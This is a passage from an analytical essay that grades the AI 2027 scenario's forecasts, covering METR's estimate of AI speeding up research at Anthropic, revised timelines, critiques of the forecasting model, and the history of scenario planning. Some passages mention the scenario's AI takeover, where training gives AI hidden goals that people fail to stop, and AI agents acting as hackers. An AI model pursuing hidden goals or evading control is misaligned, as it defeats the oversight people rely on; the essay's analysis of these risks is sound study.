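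A valuation reflects what investors expect, so this gap suggests that they do not expect the growth that the story describes next. The gap could also reflect Anthropic's commitment to spend nearly $900 billion, or the warning in its filing that growth may slow sharply, which Ehsan (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

### The speed-up of AI research

AI 2027 predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI. This is the scenario's most important claim for the year, because everything in its 2027 depends on it. When the authors published their first grades, the claim looked unlikely to come true. The best evidence was METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, and a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI doubled their coding speed. Because coding is only part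 of research, the authors inferred a much smaller effect on overall progress, even from the survey.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the evidence in November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on its models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

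METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This matches the scenario's 1.9 only by coincidence. The scenario compares algorithmic progress with and without help from AI, while METR compared all progress, including progress from more computing power, with that of an earlier period.

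Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the report, explained how to get from one to the other. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, put it, capability is the product of training compute and better algorithms. Suppose that each normally contributes half of the growth, as Aschenbrenner had estimated. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double:

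0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

To allow for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of two to three times for the speed-up in algorithms, which is above the scenario's 1.9. Researchers' work has to speed up by more than that, because they also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so Cotra's range requires four to nine times and the scenario's 1.9 requires about 3.6. Cotra thought the speed-up in labour might now be about ten times, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's employees informally reported about twelve.

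The claim could still be false. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Putting 1.4 into the equation above gives an algorithmic speed-up of 1.8, just short of the scenario's figure, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80%. Economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed the findings, but on reflection argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but companies use separate computing power to test ideas.

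In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which they judged to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. On this point, the April 2025 scenario was therefore more accurate than the forecasts its authors later replaced it with.

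Oddly, the least accurate prediction for 2025 became one of the most accurate for 2026. AI's contribution probably grew quickly in between, but some of the reversal may be due to a change of measure. The authors graded 2025 using surveys and a trial with outside developers, while the later estimate comes from one company's benchmark scores.

### Time horizons, hacking and China

The original AI 2027 model puts the 80% coding time horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026 if events keep pace with the story. The newer model puts it at about a year, some 17 times as long. Which of these horizons AI has reached depends on the tasks used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons at a 50% success rate are around 20 times longer for software tasks with easily checked results than for METR's standard set. They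 seem to be a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies as on METR's set. A grader could therefore report that time horizons are far ahead of the story or well behind it.

The AI in *AI 2027* takes over research, which includes plenty of work that nobody can check quickly. Very long time horizons on easily checked tasks are therefore weaker evidence that AI could take over research than they appear when reported as a single number.

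In the story, the training that makes OpenBrain's model good at coding and browsing also makes it a good hacker. When the authors graded this claim in February, they thought models were already very useful to human hackers but were unsure how much the models could do alone. By August they were treating AI agents as a threat in their own right. In the story, OpenBrain has by this point protected itself against world-class criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was that well protected, because neither was secure against current AI agents, though they thought the companies might do better on protecting model weights alone. Capable AI hackers and weak defences both make the theft in the story's next chapter easier to imagine.

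The prediction about China's government has fared worst. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and prioritised acquiring computing power. They are not experts on China, as they point out, and a secret programme would be hard to see. They still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of the country's share of the world's computing power. Chinese models are also about as far behind as in the story, so the gap stayed roughly as predicted without the policy that was supposed to keep it from widening. The predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story were also better about technology than about what governments and the public would do with it.

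### How the authors' dates moved

The authors moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. Much of the 2025 change came from a model they released that December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

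| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 or sooner | In 2027 or sooner |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, at which the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The shift in the last row is therefore bigger than it looks from the dates. The forecasts made since August are also based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so their dates are somewhat earlier than they would be in a forecast of what will actually happen.

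In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how often time horizons were doubling from every five and a half months to every four. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

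In August the authors added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. For the coding method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. His full forecast was earlier, partly because it allows for AI accelerating further research.

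The November post is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All its authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, as it does in the story, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. They used several methods, which gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods draw on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

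Others changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Tadepalli objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research, whereas sceptics had always doubted the step from there to superintelligence.

The scenario's own record had little effect on these revisions. In August Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier to account for the 75% grade. Lifland then changed his expectations by at least two years because of METR's evidence about a single company.

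## The case for trusting the later steps more

Some people trust the later steps of *AI 2027* more because the early ones went fairly well, and they give three arguments. The first is that someone who foresaw several changes in AI has shown good judgement, which is a reason to trust their next predictions. The second is that the causes behind the early steps, such as more computing power and better training, may also produce the later ones. The third is that if a scenario has the right events in the right order but predicts them too early, readers can keep the events and move the dates later.

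### The author's judgement

The introduction to *AI 2027* appeals to the record of its lead author, Kokotajlo, by listing "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario, along with trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that someone who didn't know the date of Kokotajlo's 2021 story could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. He also mentioned that, among others on the team, Lifland had ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research institute, and Jonas Vollmer's investment firm had invested early in Anthropic. But Alexander wrote that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

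Because this argument is about the forecaster's skill, it can persuade readers who have no view of their own about how AI works. It is weaker if a forecaster without special insight was likely to do as well. If thousands of people had written such stories in 2021, a few would have done well by luck. Kokotajlo told Collier that full stories are rare, because most forecasters give dates and probabilities for single events. That makes luck a less likely explanation, although people picked out his story partly because it went well.

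Kokotajlo's 2021 story was more accurate about technology than about politics. His judgement about the later steps should therefore count for more on whether AI will automate research than on whether Chinese spies will steal a model or a committee will vote to keep using one.

### How far Kokotajlo and Collier would go

Collier's example is useful because she didn't want to be persuaded. She described herself as a "sensible moderate" by instinct and found some events in the second half of *AI 2027* implausible. Then she looked at the 2021 story again, thought it "pretty right", and became more worried about *AI 2027*. She also agreed with an online remark that bullish futurists had a better record on AI than sensible moderates. Kokotajlo cited Shane Legg, who in the 2000s expected artificial general intelligence in the late 2020s and went on to co-found DeepMind. Kokotajlo conceded that some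 people had been too bullish, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but thought they were a clear minority.

Recent forecasts support Collier's comparison. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked several groups' predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments, did worst, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd ranked *AI 2027* among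 the most accurate forecasts.

However, most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd thought they were right. The bullish forecasters have the better record on AI's capabilities and revenue, but nobody has a record yet on whether AI transforms the economy within a few years, as the later steps require.

When Collier asked how much his record should move her towards thinking he was generally right, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He thought *AI 2027* was the easier forecast in one way, because it looked fewer years ahead, but it covers more technological change. The 2021 story went from models that predict text to models that generate it, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of agents, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new architectures,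 and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He concluded that people should generally expect this to be harder to predict.

The difficulty of predicting a scenario's later transitions depends more on whether they resemble the earlier ones than on how many there are. A forecaster with an 80% chance of getting each transition right has a 51% chance of getting three in a row right and a 41% chance of getting four. If the later transitions are less familiar and the chance falls to 60% each, the chance of getting four in a row right is 13%.

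Collier also raised the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo thought people overused it, calling claims extraordinary when they merely disagreed with them, but he accepted two versions. One is to imagine reading the 2021 story in 2021, ask how much like science fiction it would have seemed, and compare that with how *AI 2027* seems now. The other is the rule of probability that a claim with a low initial credence needs more evidence.

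Kokotajlo gave the example of economists who think that growth of more than 10% a year is impossible because it has never happened. He said that growth is much faster today than it used to be, so it could speed up again. Rabbits and grass also show that complex physical things can reproduce in weeks. Two hundred years ago, the economists' reasoning would have led them to reject everything that has happened since. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, someone who predicted that they would not live through an industrial revolution would have been right. Kokotajlo accepted this and agreed that each layer of speculation makes a story less probable.

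Kokotajlo's examples show that very fast growth is possible, and Collier is right about how often such breaks occur. A reader's initial credence in Kokotajlo's general view of AI therefore matters a great deal. Suppose two readers agree that his record is ten times as probable if that view is correct as if it is not. A reader who started at 20% moves to 71%, while one who started at 1% moves to 9%, so they can still disagree about the later steps.

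### The same causes

The argument from shared causes applies no matter who made the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that when the team began writing, Kokotajlo thought AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long-horizon agency, meaning the ability to make progress on a task over many steps and a long time. Kokotajlo thought the main job left was to train them for it. On this view, the coding agent of 2025 and the automated researcher of 2027 come from the same process, and each increase in the length of task AI can complete is evidence that the process works.

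Todd had made a similar argument in March 2025. He named four drivers of progress and predicted that all of them would keep working through 2028:

- pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text
- reinforcement learning, in which it learns from trial and error
- test-time compute, which lets it think for longer before answering
- agent scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks

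They have all kept working so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, also treats near-term forecasts as a way to track a view like the one in *AI 2027*.

A simple calculation shows how much early successes can raise the probability of a later step. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the drivers will keep working. If they do, each early step has a probability of 80% and the later step 40%. If they don't, the probabilities are 30% and 5%.

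| Early steps that have happened | Credence that the drivers work | Credence in the later step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 23% |
| One | 73% | 30% |
| Two | 88% | 36% |
| Three | 95% | 38% |

Each early step that comes true raises the probability of the later step, but by less than the one before, and the probability can't exceed 40% however many come true. That limit is the probability of the later step if the drivers work. Raising it would require evidence about what happens between the drivers and the later step.

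The gap between automating coding and automating research consists of the other skills researchers need. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland wrote that everyone agrees these skills are necessary. Some people expect automated coding to be enough to automate the rest, while others expect progress in coding to carry over well enough to the other skills. He told AXRP that a fast takeoff would probably come from research taste, which includes judging which experiments are worth running. He said the most important number was how quickly AI gains this taste as its general capabilities improve, and that almost nobody had studied this publicly.

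In August, the AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research which suggest that Anthropic's Opus 5 has as much research taste as human experts on tasks with verifiable answers. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, took this as a reason to expect automated coding sooner as well. The results are relevant to the later steps because the takeoff depends on research taste. But much research doesn't have verifiable answers, and the results don't cover it.

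Shared causes give much less reason to expect the takeover, because computing power, revenue and coding skill can all grow as predicted whether or not the resulting AI has the goals its makers intended. Evidence about that has to come from how AI systems behave and how well people can control them.

### Moving the dates

The AI Futures Project has turned the record into a forecasting method, which it describes in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It has four steps:

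1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
4. Expect the rest of the future to go correspondingly faster or slower.

In August, Kokotajlo judged that events were still roughly on track for *AI 2027*, only slower. The calculation starts in April 2025, when the scenario came out, and divides the time from then to each event in the story by the pace multiplier:

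expected date = 2025.25 + (date in the story − 2025.25) ÷ pace

In the story, the takeoff runs from around the start of 2027 to around the start of 2028. At 65% of the story's speed, the time until the takeoff begins grows from 1.75 years to about 2.7, and the time until it ends grows from 2.75 years to about 4.2. The takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029 and last about 18 months instead of 12.

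| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

In its February assessment, the AI Futures Project also expected growth in training compute and the human workforce to slow down. It therefore set its forecasting model to match the stretched dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown back in. This moved the predicted takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will automate chip design, which would shorten the takeoff. Adjusting for the slowdown is reasonable, but it makes the result depend partly on the project's own model of AI progress, so the result is a less independent check on the project's other forecasts.

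Kokotajlo and colleagues have treated the method as one source of evidence among several. The adjusted dates had the takeoff starting before 2029, Kokotajlo's median at the time, but lasting about two years rather than the one he expected. In April, they mentioned the stretched scenario among their reasons for moving their dates earlier.

There is good reason to expect a careful scenario to predict events too early. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, readers pointed out that adding up the most likely duration of each step usually gives a total that is too short. A step can take many times longer than expected, but it can't take less than no time, so delays tend to outweigh the time saved. A scenario can therefore have the right sequence of events even if they happen at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace.

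### What would break the method

Stretching the story's timeline assumes that the later steps will happen and that they will slow down by about the same factor as the early ones. The pace so far doesn't establish either. At 75% of the story's speed, the one-year takeoff would take 16 months. Lifland himself isn't certain that the same factor will hold. When he spoke to AXRP, his median time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and he gave about a 20% chance that it would take ten years or more.

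The clearest failure would be if AI automated coding roughly on the scenario's stretched timeline but overall research barely sped up because experiments, judgement or computing power held it back. There would then be no reason to expect superintelligence a year or two later. Large differences in pace between measures of progress would be an earlier warning, because the later steps depend on some kinds of progress much more than others.

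The method also fails if the forecast started from the wrong point. The forecasters overestimated how much AI was already contributing to research in early 2025, and they later acknowledged that this makes a pace multiplier less natural. If AI's contribution grows as predicted but from a lower level, the events that depend on it are all late by roughly the same amount. A one-year delay puts the end of the takeoff at the start of 2029, whereas a 65% pace puts it in mid-2029, and the difference grows for later events.

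Events that never happen are harder to handle, because stretching the timeline can make a wrong prediction look like a late one. In August, for example, someone could have defended the failed mid-2026 prediction about China's government by saying that events were moving at 75% of the story's speed, so the predicted event wasn't due until about December.

Someone using the method needs to decide beforehand how late a step can be before it counts as wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* applied a similar approach to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI. It set out what would have to happen in the years up to 2027 for the forecast to be likely, and described the lack of intermediate predictions from Anthropic as unfortunate.

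The method would also fail if companies deliberately slowed down. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. If companies did this, the later steps could come much later than the stretched dates, or never, even if the scenario had been right about the technology.

The same post suggests that the constant factor may already be too low. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027, which becomes about May 2028 at 75% of the story's speed. The post now forecasts one in 2027, which would require the remaining progress to happen at nearly the story's original speed or faster. The most important of many influences on this forecast was METR's rough estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. That estimate is uncertain, but it concerns the process that is supposed to produce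 the later steps.

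## The case that early accuracy says little about the later steps

A sceptic can accept every favourable grade for *AI 2027* and still believe its later steps no more than before. Most of the grades measure how well the scenario extended trends in computing power, benchmark scores and revenue. The alarming events depend instead on whether AI can run its own research, how fast that research would go, and what people in power do about it.

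### Premises the early steps leave untested

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has made this argument. In *Links For October 2025* (2025), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he linked to *Checking in on AI-2027*, which had found the August predictions coming true a few weeks late. He added that these early successes aren't necessarily much evidence about the later predictions, because the early ones were mostly simple extrapolations of benchmark scores, while the later ones depend on "a more controversial theory of recursive self-improvement".

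Alexander had no obvious motive to play down a success he shared in, and he knew how the team had made its forecasts. The scenario's appendix, as quoted in the essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, also describes the forecasts before the takeoff as "heavily informed by extrapolating straight lines".

Recursive self-improvement means that AI improves AI, and the improved AI then does so faster. An obvious objection is that progress needs computing power as well as researchers, and more researchers don't produce more chips. Alexander gave the team's answer in April 2025. About half of AI's progress since 2020 had come from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. If algorithmic progress became ten times as fast while computing power stayed constant, overall progress would still be five times as fast:

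0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

But researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly accepted this, and expected faster and cleverer researchers to find ways around it. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. The team expected these modest gains to build on one another and produce superintelligence in about a year.

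A correct forecast of a benchmark score in 2025 doesn't test the reasoning behind the scenario's later steps. Even a measured speed-up in research tests only part of it, because a one-time gain at first looks the same as the start of a series of compounding gains.

One reader of the October check-in said that even a hardcore sceptic would not have expected the scenario to be much less accurate by then. Another reader, who accepted that label, replied that their technical expectations matched the scenario until the start of 2027. They could imagine Agent-1, the scenario's model for 2026, making research 50% faster, although they were unsure how much AI was helping at the time. They joked that managing 50 agents might make people feel productive while halving their speed.

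This reader stopped believing the story at Agent-2, which they understood to "close the loop", meaning that people could still improve its research but were no longer necessary for it. They called that a jump rather than an extrapolation and mostly expected it not to happen. Someone with these views could see every technical prediction for 2025 and 2026 come true without coming any closer to believing the rest of the story.

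The early steps bear on some of the story's later premises much more than on others:

| Later step | What it requires | How far the early steps test this |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Coding ability keeps growing quickly | Quite far |
| AI that does all AI research, August 2027 | AI also learns to choose good experiments | A little |
| Superintelligence, December 2027 | Gains in research speed compound despite limited computing power | They test the first gains, not the compounding |
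| AI takeover | Training gives AI hidden goals, and people fail to stop it | Hardly at all |

A defender of the scenario can answer that events have begun to test the theory of self-improvement. METR's report on Anthropic, which came out a year after Alexander's remark, estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That is arguably more than either side had expected at this stage. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from November 2025, three of the *AI 2027* team and two critics agreed that until AI could match top humans at virtually everything, automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because some other part would become the bottleneck.

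This answer has some force against Alexander's version of the argument, which he wrote before the evidence existed. It has less force against the reader who objected to Agent-2, because Anthropic's researchers still direct the work. The critics in the joint essay thought that a lack of real-world data, among other things, could hold back self-improvement, and faster research at one company does not show that they are wrong. METR's finding would be just as informative if nobody had written *AI 2027*. It is a reason to take the later steps more seriously because it measures research speed, not because the story's earlier chapters were accurate.

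### Many curves through the same points

Even when an early step tests the right trend, it may not show where the trend is heading. In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal made this case against the model behind the scenario's date for the superhuman coder. The model starts with the 80% coding time horizon, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025, and estimates when it will become long enough for a superhuman coder.

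The forecasters considered two main curves. On an exponential curve the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, with a central estimate of 4.5 months. On the faster curve, to which they gave about 45% of the probability, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4 and the third about 3.6. The total time for *n* doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

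However large *n* becomes, the total never reaches 45 months, so in under four years the curve passes every finite time horizon. The model then shortens the wait on both curves to allow for AI's help with research. Without that adjustment, they compare as follows:

| Time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 months | 8.6 months |
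| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| About 6 working weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| About 4 working years | 15 | 67.5 months | 35.7 months |

The curves reach one-hour tasks within two weeks of each other, a gap too small to detect in data this noisy, but they reach tasks of four working years more than two and a half years apart. Someone who saw AI reach one-hour tasks on schedule would learn that time horizons were growing quickly, but not which curve they were following.

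Titotal also ran the model backwards to compare it with existing AI systems. The faster curve missed the historical data badly, and the exponential curve came closer. The model's estimate of how much AI sped up research fell below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that AI slowed research down in those years.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and a colleague replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that much of this came from a bug. The model's research speed-up starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these numbers, about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a speed-up of about 1.9. With the bug fixed, the faster curve fits the past much better and the exponential curve fits the earliest points worse.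 Lifland and his colleagues admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they hadn't checked it before publication.

Fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. That fix and other corrections, many prompted by titotal and another critic, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

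These corrections changed the date by more than two years, and no event in the world prompted them. A forecaster's predictions for the first few months can therefore look good even if the model behind the later dates contains a large error.

Titotal's more general objection, which applies even to a model without bugs, is that curves that fit the past about equally well can give very different forecasts. Titotal fitted two such curves, each with three adjustable numbers. By 2030, one reaches infinity and the other reaches a time horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points mattered, and got dates for a superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never. The "never" curve levels off at ten hours, a ceiling titotal chose arbitrarily. If AI passes that ceiling, a sceptic can redraw the curve with a higher one.

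The forecasters agreed that many lines fit the data and that the recent acceleration in time horizons wasn't strong evidence for the faster curve. In a separate exchange on its blog, the AI Futures Project also agreed that exponential trends are generally much more common than faster ones. But in the reply to titotal, the forecasters concluded that the faster curve had deserved more than 45%, for two reasons that don't depend on recent data.

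There are two reasons to think time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. First, a time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that beat people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite one. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AI can reach that level after a finite amount of progress, the trend must become faster than exponential at some point. Second, long tasks mostly use the same skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, where more depends on specialised knowledge.

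Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows when the curve bends. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take people weeks to months, but he called his estimates highly uncertain. A reader who finds the arguments convincing has reason to expect rapid progress eventually, and would have had the same reason if the predictions for 2025 had failed.

The forecasters' best answer is that titotal's argument doesn't support late dates either. Most of the six curves produce a superhuman coder within about ten years, and the data can neither single out the fast curve nor rule it out. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AI forecasts in that decision because they are speculative is in effect assuming that advanced AI is far away. This is a good reason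 to plan for several dates, but it doesn't make the scenario's early accuracy more useful for choosing between them.

### When politics decides the outcome

Even a correct forecast of AI's abilities would settle only part of a scenario. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argued on December 1 that the best-known AI forecasters had earned their reputations on an easier subject. Nardo thought their "alpha", an investor's term for an edge over the market, came from taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction, and from working out conceptually why AI might be misaligned. Nardo expected politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture to increasingly decide how AI goes, and thought the old methods often can't predict those or give the wrong answer.

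Nardo pointed to the gap in accuracy between the technical and political predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story and saw a similar pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it has China centralising its AI research by mid-2026, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. *Situational Awareness* is a partial parallel. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), the essay's clearest error, about open models, affects its geopolitical argument more than people recognise.

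Nardo considered it important whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, whether any job losses from AI will lead to a populist backlash and against whom, and whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. These questions have no trend line to extend. A forecaster may have good answers to them, but a record of predicting benchmark scores accurately is little reason to think so.

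Nardo also argued that the forecasts had become less precise. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story alone, during a weekend workshop, and gave a single account of the world five years ahead. *AI 2027* took a team months and covers a shorter period, but it has wide probability distributions and two endings. Nardo took this as a sign that the subject had become harder to predict.

This is the weakest part of the case. Forecasters who publish a range may simply be more candid about their uncertainty than a forecaster who publishes a single story. The 2021 story also ended before the takeover, so it did not cover the period that *AI 2027* has to cover. Superintelligence would be hard to forecast even if politics did not change.

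Defenders can also reply that the technical predictions may hold even if a political one fails. China didn't centralise its research, yet the best Chinese models are about as far behind as the scenario predicted. Nardo also credited the forecasters with foresight about misalignment, which matters more to the takeover than how Chinese companies are organised. And if the takeoff lasts about a year, governments may have little time to change its course.

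These replies help most with forecasts that assume nobody intervenes. Nardo observed that the AI Futures Project's modelling treats the political response as an outside input. That is a sensible way to study the technology, but a reader who wants to know what will happen also has to estimate how likely intervention is. Suppose a reader gives a takeoff by 2029 a 40% chance if nobody slows AI down and a negligible chance if someone does, and thinks the two cases equally likely. The overall chance is 20%. If the reader raises the 40% to 60% because of the scenario's technical record, the overall chance becomes 30%. To go above 50%, the reader would need a reason to think that governments and companies won't intervene.

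In *AI 2027*, the committee's vote about Agent-4 decides between the two endings, so the choice is political. If the scenario's technical predictions have been accurate, it may be more likely that such a committee will one day meet, which would make both endings more likely. But the vote is so close that two members could change the ending by changing their minds.

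## The view that scenarios should not be scored as predictions

Supporters and sceptics of *AI 2027* disagree about what its grades prove, but both think it makes sense to grade it. Many people who write scenarios for companies and governments would not grade it. They work in a tradition called scenario planning, which began in the 1950s as a way to prepare for futures nobody can predict. In this tradition, whether a scenario comes true does not count for or against its writer. If *AI 2027* is a scenario of this kind, its early steps coming true gives no reason to believe the later ones, because readers were never asked to believe either.

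### How planners build a set of scenarios

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, became known at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, for describing how a thermonuclear war might unfold and how a country might survive it. He left in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold the approach to companies. According to Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), companies were interested because their own forecasts extended recent sales, growth and spending into the next few years, and by the late 1960s many planners thought they had invested millions in futures that would never come. Kahn instead offered stories about how politics, technology and society might change over decades.

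The oil company Shell was an early client. Two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined a Hudson exercise in 1967 that looked ahead to 2000. According to Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the exercise produced essentially two pictures of the world, one with free trade and steady growth and one with protectionism, government control and declining oil companies.

In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) described how the method developed at Shell. He first tried it at Shell's French company, where the two large uncertainties were how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market. Two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios. Wack found them almost useless because they restated what managers already knew was uncertain and pointed to conflicting strategies.

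Wack concluded that planners should first work out what is already bound to happen, which he called the predetermined elements. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the effects will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later. Every scenario in a set should include the predetermined elements, and the scenarios should differ in what is still uncertain.

Paul Schoemaker, of the Wharton business school, turned this craft into a step-by-step procedure in a 1995 article for the *Sloan Management Review*. Planners choose a time frame, list the people and organisations with a stake, and write down the trends and main uncertainties. They combine the uncertainties into a few contrasting stories, remove combinations that contradict themselves, and research the gaps in their knowledge. Managers then use the stories to test their decisions.

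Planners write several scenarios because a plan that suits one future may fail in another. Wack wanted each set to include a "surprise-free" scenario, in which events go as managers expect. He thought such a future rarely came about, but that managers were likely to reject the whole set if it left out their own outlook.

Most planners refuse to give the scenarios probabilities. The theoretical reason, given by Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, is that probabilities are legitimate only when someone can list everything that might happen. That is possible for the roll of a die, but not for the state of the oil market in 15 years. A planner who gave each of three scenarios a 30% chance would leave 10% for everything nobody had thought of, with no good basis for that number.

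Wack's more practical reason was that forecasts are right often enough that companies come to rely on them, but fail at turning points, when companies need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

Neither argument is decisive. A forecaster can explicitly assign some probability to surprises. And a company that spends more on preparing for one scenario than for another is already treating it as more likely, or as more damaging if it happens.

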